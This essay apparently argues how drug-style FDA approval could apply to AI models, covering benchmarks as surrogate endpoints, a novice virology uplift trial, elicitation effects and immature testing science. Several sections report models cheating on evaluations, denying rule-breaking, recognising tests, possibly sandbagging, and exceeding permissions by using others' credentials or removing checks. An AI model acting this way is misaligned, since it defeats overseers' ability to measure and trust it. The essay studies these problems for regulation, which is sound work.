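AI developers do much of their testing with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A high score on virology questions harms nobody, just as a smaller tumour is not the same thing as a longer life. Both are useful only if they predict the outcome that matters, so a benchmark is best thought of as a candidate surrogate endpoint. (Many benchmarks also have faults of their own, even as measures of what they claim to measure.)

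In its draft guidance, the FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". It accepts a surrogate if scientific evidence links a drug's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the real outcome. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, and one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval if the drug meets certain other criteria.

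To validate a benchmark this way, researchers would have to give people different models, or no model, measure how well those people did at a real task, and check whether the models with higher scores helped more. They would need several models, because a single result fits almost any theory about how scores relate to people's performance, and they would need to repeat the work as models improved.

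### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

One trial shows what each step of that work would involve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

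The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Success in these three was the main endpoint, which the researchers registered in advance. The virus was a common laboratory one that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

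Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. That difference was far from statistically significant, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any single task. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant.

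Hong and colleagues later pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of its participants completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These extra analyses suggest that AI helped somewhat, but the researchers designed the pooled one because they had seen how few people succeeded. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study had ended, though before they knew who had been in which group.

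The trial was too small to determine whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An approval process that relies on trials looking for harm has to deal with the incentive to run weak ones. When a drug company is trying to show that its drug works, a small, noisy trial usually hurts the company because the noise hides the benefit. In a trial that looks for harm, the noise helps the company, which can run a weak trial, find no significant difference and ask for approval.

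Drug trials offer a partial remedy. A company that wants to show its drug is no worse than an existing one must pick a margin, and the trial must rule out any larger difference. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to rule out, say, a doubling of novices' success. On the main endpoint, the interval for the AI group's relative success rate ran from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) Because this interval includes a doubling, the models would have failed the regulator's test, even though the trial found no significant increase in risk.

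### What the trial can tell a regulator

The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts, but their effect on beginners was small, which is a reason not to treat those scores as a validated surrogate. The participants' records suggest some reasons for the gap. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might catch the errors and get much more from the same model, in which case the benchmarks could predict how much a model helps experts but overstate how much it helps beginners. Benchmarks would therefore need to be validated separately for each group a regulator worries about.

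The trial used a surrogate endpoint because no ethics board would let researchers measure whether people succeed in making a dangerous pathogen. It used a stand-in, split the work into separate tasks and supplied a ready-made laboratory. The FDA has a similar difficulty with drugs against chemical and biological weapons, since researchers cannot poison volunteers to test an antidote. Its Animal Rule, described in a footnote to the agency's draft guidance, allows it to accept evidence from suitable animal studies when human trials would be unethical or unfeasible. An AI regulator would probably need to accept laboratory stand-ins for similar reasons.

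The trial also tested more than one product. Participants could switch between three companies' models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. In a drug trial, this would be like letting patients choose among several drugs and adding new ones during the trial. The design was a sensible way to find out what AI access did for novices that summer, but a regulator could not use the results to decide whether to approve one company's model.

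Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models than the ones in the trial. They caution against using the results to estimate the worst case, since both models and people's skill with them are improving. The trial is now mainly useful as a design that others could repeat. It shows that researchers can define a population, a comparison and an endpoint for at least one serious harm.

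### Applications, models and a short list of harms

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from its meeting of experts, addresses most of these difficulties by proposing FDA-style review for applications. It argues that testing is most practical when it focuses on the eventual use, and that reviewing the underlying model raises "potentially intractable" problems, such as identifying every possible harm in advance. The memo would still require developers to document their models, including the training data, and suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide for overseeing the models themselves.

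Drug-style approval works well when an application has a definite job. Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to summarise hospital notes. Reviewers could compare its summaries of a representative sample of notes with doctors' summaries, count the serious omissions, and weigh the time saved against the errors. Evidence of this kind is feasible to collect. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have already run randomised trials of language models in education and software development.

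Approving individual applications does much less about dangers that come with the model itself. Mythos Preview's ability to attack software, for example, did not depend on which product contained the model. Nobody would apply for approval of a bioweapons assistant, and a person who wanted that kind of help would use a general chatbot or download an open-weight model instead of using an approved application. General chatbots are also hard to approve this way because they are applications with no fixed use.

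The memo's objection to reviewing models is strongest against a regulator that tries to find every harm. A regulator could instead set limits for a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and apply them to both new models and updates. For each harm, it would specify who might cause it, what help they already have without the model, which outcome counts and how large an increase is tolerable. The novice trial gives an example of the first three. The American executive order of June 2026 in effect lists only cyber abilities.

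A full trial for every model would be too slow. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out about six months later. It would be more practical to run large trials occasionally, use them to work out what benchmark scores mean, and rely on the benchmarks between trials. This would resemble accelerated approval, with the added risk that a new model might help people in ways the older trials had not captured.

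The tolerable increase in risk would be the hardest thing to set. Drug reviewers accept more risk from a drug that does more good, but a regulator working from a list of harms has no benefit to weigh against them. A model that could greatly speed up vaccine research would face the same limit as one that people mostly use for entertainment. The developer of a hosted model can avoid this problem by restricting access. If only vetted vaccine researchers can use the model, the regulator again has a defined population and use to assess, and can reasonably allow more risk.

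A list of harms would miss faults like GPT-4o's flattery, so an approval would mean only that the developer had shown that the listed harms were within their limits. Users could easily think it meant that the model was safe for anything they might ask. A regulator would therefore need something like drug law's limits on promotion to stop developers from overstating the approval in their advertising.

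## Abilities that testing does not reveal

A regulator that sets limits for a few severe harms has to find out whether a model exceeds them. Tests are much better at showing that a model exceeds a limit than at showing that it doesn't. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts they gave it, and somebody else may get further with the same model next year. The evidence a developer submits for approval would mostly be failed attempts like this.

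Weak elicitation is one reason tests miss abilities. Elicitation is AI researchers' term for bringing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. Testers may also not look for an ability because earlier, smaller models never had it, and a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Models get steadily better at predicting text as they get larger, but their score on a particular task sometimes stays near zero through several sizes and then climbs steeply. Researchers call the abilities behind such jumps emergent. If emergent abilities are common, a regulator can't learn much about next year's models by testing this year's.

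Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole number right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60% of the time. The score can therefore jump even when the model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually. Carpenter and Ezell cite this work as one reason they think tests of a model's behaviour can mislead.

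The argument doesn't prove that every jump is an artefact, so it should only partly reassure a regulator. Some dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. For those tasks the harsh score is the right measure of danger, but it gives little warning. Testers are more likely to anticipate a jump if they also record how many steps a model completes, as Hong and colleagues did with the beginners in their laboratory trial.

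### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two scaffolds, or "harnesses". The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

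Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but that explains almost none of the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model therefore scored between 17.5% and 99.9%, depending on the testers' choices. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so careful elicitation doesn't always cost more.

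OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and, in long games, dropped the oldest part of the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

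ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models. A regulator worried about danger should care more about the highest score anyone can reach, since a person who wants to misuse a model will pick whatever scaffold works best. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise from 7.8%.

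Better elicitation has added to models' abilities for years. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it tools or having it reason step by step. It measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute the model would have needed to reach the same score without it. Most gains were more than fivefold and some were more than 20-fold, while any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On one coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, even though GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times or so as much compute to train. A regulator that had approved GPT-3.5 on the grounds that it was safely weaker than GPT-4 would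 have needed to reconsider that approval.

Those numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that favor their techniques. Many gains were confined to one kind of task, and gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. Developers have since built many of these methods into their models, so the figures describe earlier models. But some techniques helped large models much more than small ones, so testers can't assume that a scaffold that did little for one model will do little for its successor.

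### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, in hours of human work, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

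METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

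Each way of scoring assumes something that METR didn't observe. Treating cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Treating it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the bug is also an ability, and a regulator concerned with cyberattacks would want to know about it. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

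METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That was probably the most sensible conclusion available, but it relies partly on the model being close to the trend, which a regulator would want the test to check.

More than one tester has found models cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five of the leading models it examined broke the rules in cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

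### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions and asking which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

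A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so researchers also count how often a model mentions this possibility in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than its earlier models did. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no sign of evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

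The rates vary widely with the test, though. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of its 15 models. The rates also depend on what the testers can read. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of recognition in 5.1% of the model's full reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

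Whether a model recognizes a test matters to a regulator only if recognition changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effects differed in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to represent being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company says this could mean either that real users may get more harmful help than the tests suggest, or that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

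The most informative study compares tests directly with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it tested nearly the opposite behaviour. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, but the result undermines the common assumption that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

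Most of this evidence concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would be a greater problem for an approval system that limits dangerous abilities. None of these results shows a model hiding a dangerous ability this way, but an ordinary test couldn't distinguish a model that was hiding one from a model that lacked it.

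METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, and testing before release traditionally doesn't provide that access. At least one outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

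### How far drugs have the same problem

Some drug effects are also discovered late, partly because patients combine drugs in ways that no trial included. Grapefruit juice makes some drugs much stronger by blocking an enzyme that breaks them down, which researchers discovered by accident while studying how alcohol affects a blood pressure drug. A good scaffold does roughly the same for a model. In both cases the product is unchanged, but its effect is greater than the one testers measured.

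Drug reviewers, however, assess a product whose chemistry doesn't change after approval, and what pharmacologists learn about one drug's interactions often shows them which interactions to look for in the next. AI testers have much less prior knowledge to guide them, and people tend to test for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

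A molecule also cannot respond to being studied. Because patients can, many drug trials don't tell them who is getting the drug, so that hope affects both groups alike. An AI model can itself respond to being tested, so testers would have to hide the test from the model. Their nearest equivalent to a comparison group is the model's behaviour in real use, as in OpenAI's study, and they have very little of that before release.

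### Making a failed test mean more

A model's failure on a test is more informative when testers have tried hard to get it to succeed. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available, which for severe harms should include fine-tuning the model on the task. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and may also expose a model that is holding back, because the training rewards correct answers. Testers should also examine the model without its safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability and attackers may find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently for this purpose.

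Failing a safety test can be stronger evidence about a model than passing one. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded the authorised target 48% of the time, which establishes a problem. GPT-6 Astra never did so. That result is encouraging, but newer models also tend to be better at recognising tests, so a regulator would want to see it repeated in other settings.

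OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them. Such a search can find faults that a fixed test would miss. But the results depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how often the faults occur in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes.

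Outsiders will have more time and more ideas than testers, so a regulator could add a safety margin. Drug developers do this when they choose the first dose to give people, which is usually no more than a tenth of the dose that animals tolerated, adjusted for body size. For AI, Davidson and colleagues suggest triggering protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's rules at the time, which counted a dangerous task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

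The size of the margin is partly a guess, because nobody has established a limit on what later techniques can add. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress, and a margin that wide would restrict many models that turned out to be harmless. A narrower margin could have been too small for ARC-AGI-3, where changing two settings nearly tripled a score.

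Retesting a model on a schedule avoids some of the guessing. Repeating a drug trial every year on the same molecule would be wasteful, but a model can do more with better scaffolds even if its weights don't change. A regulator could make approvals expire unless the developer repeated the tests with current methods. METR has done something similar across related models. It judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain severe risks, then tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the judgement still held.

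Re-testing may also help with test recognition. An approved model's weights stay fixed while testers learn to build more realistic tests, so the model may not recognize newer tests even if it could recognize older ones. A limited release would also give testers records of real use to compare with their test results. Both methods work best for a hosted model, because the developer of an open-weight model would have few such records and could do little about copies already downloaded if the new results were bad.

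## How mature the testing science is

Drug reviewers can interpret a bad test result because researchers have spent decades finding out what such results lead to. Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as their example of a risk that regulators know how to measure, and learning to measure it took a lot of work. AI testers also have plenty of results, but they know much less about what those results lead to.

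### From a blood test to a warning label

The liver breaks down many drugs, so drug injuries often occur there. A company first gives repeated doses of the drug to two animal species, usually a rodent and a non-rodent, and examines their livers and blood. These studies catch many substances that would poison anyone at a high enough dose. They often miss drugs that injure only a few susceptible people, so doctors also test patients' blood throughout the human trials.

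The two most important measurements for detecting liver damage from a drug are ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells leak into the blood, and bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice when a failing liver stops clearing it. A rise in ALT alone is hard to interpret. Tacrine, an early Alzheimer's drug, pushed ALT above three times the normal limit in about a quarter of patients, yet very few of them had serious liver injury. When bilirubin rises too, the result is much more worrying, because it means the liver has lost so many cells that it no longer works properly. Hyman Zimmerman, an American physician, observed that at least one in ten patients with jaundice from this kind of drug damage died, an observation drug reviewers call Hy's law.

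FDA guidance from 2009 turned the observation into a rule. A patient is a Hy's law case if ALT or a related enzyme reaches three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, with no sign of blocked bile flow and no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis. One case worries reviewers, and two strongly suggest that the drug will cause severe liver injury in wider use. If one in 1,000 patients on the drug meets the definition, about one in 10,000 will probably die or need a liver transplant, so a trial can reveal a lethal risk before the drug has killed anyone.

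The FDA applied the rule to tolvaptan, which slows a hereditary kidney disease. Three patients in the company's studies met the definition, and in 2013 the FDA declined to approve the drug for that disease. The company ran another trial with monthly blood tests so that doctors could stop the drug early. ALT rose above three times the upper limit of normal in 5.6% of patients on tolvaptan and 1.2% on placebo, but nobody's bilirubin exceeded twice its upper limit. The FDA approved the drug for the disease in 2018 and required liver tests and its most prominent kind of warning.

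Drug approval depends on laboratories producing their results in consistent ways. The FDA wrote rules of "good laboratory practice" for animal studies in the 1970s, after its inspectors had found careless and even fabricated studies. Rules of "good clinical practice" cover consent, record-keeping and monitoring in human trials. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan began writing shared guidelines through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under those guidelines, companies write down how they will analyse a trial before they see its results, and inspectors can ask for the original records. European regulators had once accepted summaries of trial data and lower standards of proof. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe then moved towards American practice, although one might have expected the laxer standard to spread.

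### How well AI's instruments hold up

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The set is called "Verified" because programmers checked the problems in 2024. For a time, nearly every AI developer quoted its score on it. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

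OpenAI chose problems where it expected trouble, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found are about a sixth of the full set. Bad tests make a model look weaker than it is and leaked problems make it look stronger, so nobody can tell from a score how far the two faults cancel out.

Even mathematics tests, where answers are right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Regulators should expect even more errors in tests of whether a model manipulates people or helps a would-be poisoner, because those tests have no answer key.

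A benchmark can also be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test captures the quality it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test full of legal English, for example, is partly a reading test. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. A drug regulator would send back a trial submitted without a statistical comparison, but only about 16% of the benchmarks used any statistical method to compare models. In most cases, then, a reader could not tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck.

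Agents are even harder to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), says there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only whether an agent asked to book a flight booked the right one, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

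Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish newer models from current ones, so researchers write a harder one and have to work out again what its scores mean. By contrast, doctors have used the ALT blood test for liver injury since the 1950s and can compare a patient today with thousands of earlier ones.

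The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in practice. AI testers have many measurements comparable to the liver enzyme ALT, but nothing yet like Hy's law, which connects a measurement to a rate of harm.

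### Outcomes without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. With risk, as in roulette, the possible outcomes and their odds are both known. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that many dangers from AI are of the second kind. For example, people can foresee that a terrorist might use a model to help make a pathogen, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the probability, which depends on how many people try, what else they know, how good the model's help is and which safeguards fail.

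They also describe a worse problem, deep ambiguity, in which people can't even list all the possible outcomes. Regulators are then tempted to assume that the worst harm so far is about the worst that can happen.

Carpenter and Ezell count the poor match between AI evaluation and drug trials as one of the two greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI, and perhaps the greater one. Drug approval relies on harms that doctors can define and on samples large enough to estimate how likely those harms are. Whole specialities supply this knowledge. Some cardiologists, for example, study only what cancer drugs do to the heart. A reviewer who knows roughly how often a drug will damage hearts, and how badly, can weigh that against the lives it will extend. Without the probability, a regulator can't make this comparison and may simply act on the most frightening scenario. Carpenter and Ezell warn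 against this, arguing that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that anyone who imagines a disaster should also imagine how people would respond to it.

A developer can run the same test a million times, many more than the number of patients in any trial, and learn very precisely how often its model fails that test. But the developer can't learn this way how often the model will fail in use, because people will bring it tasks that the test doesn't contain. Zimmerman could connect jaundice with death because he and other doctors had seen enough patients with drug-induced jaundice to know what happened to them. AI researchers could do similar work for harms that already happen fairly often, such as agents using passwords they weren't given or chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. The objection is much stronger for catastrophes, because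 there are no cases to study.

### Drug science was immature too

The best reply to all this is that Congress required evidence of a drug's safety before anyone had most of the tools that reviewers now use to judge it. American law first required companies to submit that evidence before selling a drug in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a toxic solvent had killed more than 100 people. The streptomycin trial for tuberculosis, usually regarded as the first modern randomised trial, came out ten years later. Doctors didn't have the ALT test until the mid-1950s, and Hy's law came later still.

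The demand for evidence may have helped produce the tools for testing drugs. The AI Now Institute's report on the FDA cites Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, as arguing that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company left to itself has no motive to study certain questions, especially those whose answers might hurt sales. The FDA makes the company answer them and analyzes the data itself, sometimes contradicting the company's analysis. It publishes much of the result for doctors and other researchers. AI Now thinks today's AI industry is opaque in much the way the drug industry was before the FDA existed.

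When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, thousands of drugs already on sale had been reviewed only for safety. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine them. By 1984 the agency had dealt with about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, and neither medical practice nor the market had revealed that they didn't work.

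Carpenter and Ezell give a slightly different history, in which the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics that the agency didn't cause. In their account, the FDA's idea of testing drugs in phases owed a great deal to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute. Regulation then influenced the science in turn, for instance through the work on surrogate endpoints. So the law created a demand for evidence, but publicly funded researchers supplied many of the methods. A law requiring AI developers to prove their models safe would create the same demand, but it is less clear who would supply the methods.

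### Whether it would happen again

The science of testing AI models has less time to mature than drug regulation had. Livers don't change, so a 1960 finding about the liver enzyme ALT is still true, but findings about a particular AI benchmark may be useless in two years. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), a commission of the Washington think tank counted eighteen frontier models in eight months.

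Testing methods last longer than benchmarks. Researchers who learn how to run a trial with novices, check a test set for errors or bring out a model's hidden abilities can use those skills on the next model. Fast releases could also help, because each new model is a chance to write down what the tests predict and compare it with what happens. AI researchers get that chance far more often than liver specialists do with new drugs. But someone has to record the predictions and collect the outcomes, and no developer is currently required to do either.

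Drug regulation advanced largely through disasters, which were terrible but limited. Carpenter and Ezell concede that a gradual approach is a problem for AI, because the most severe harms might leave conditions that are hard to escape. Starting with weak tests and improving them seems reasonable for ordinary harms, but the history of drug regulation is much less reassuring about catastrophic ones.

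*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. Drug companies also design and pay for most of their own trials, and they employ many of the people who know how to run them, so Hatheway overstates the difference when she writes that in medicine society does not rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. The better contrast is between the outsiders involved in testing. In medicine, hospital doctors treat the patients in a company's trials, university researchers repeat its work, and FDA statisticians re-analyse its data. Outside AI testers have to ask developers for what they need. METR, for example, gets early access to models and computing credits from the developers it evaluates. According to the Associated Press, developers can limit what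 such evaluators see and stop using their services.

### What government testers can do

A government laboratory could break this dependence, but the American one is in poor shape. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reports that its budget is $10 million a year. The FDA spends roughly $7 billion, though much of that goes on food, medical devices and tobacco. The AP also reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, a House committee passed a bill that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

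The centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has made a more promising start. In July it announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas with exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST can keep that data private, developers can't train on it, so the platform would avoid one of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

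Britain's AI Security Institute is much stronger, with about eight times the American centre's budget, and in October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute can also compare models with one another, which is useful even when nobody knows what a score means in absolute terms. For example, it found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

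But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, whereas the FDA is assured access to the drugs it reviews. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (October 2026) mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

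Secrecy is another obstacle to AI testing developing as drug testing did. Under the June executive order, the benchmark used to decide which models the government reviews is classified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary even for Congress, so researchers can't check how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published the wider framework by mid-October. Officials may learn a lot from these reviews, but other scientists can't correct or build on work they can't see.

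Some secrecy is necessary, since a published test soon becomes training data and a list of the attacks officials can detect would help attackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sensibly suggests export controls on encryption as a model. These long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret.

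### Proposals for independent assessors

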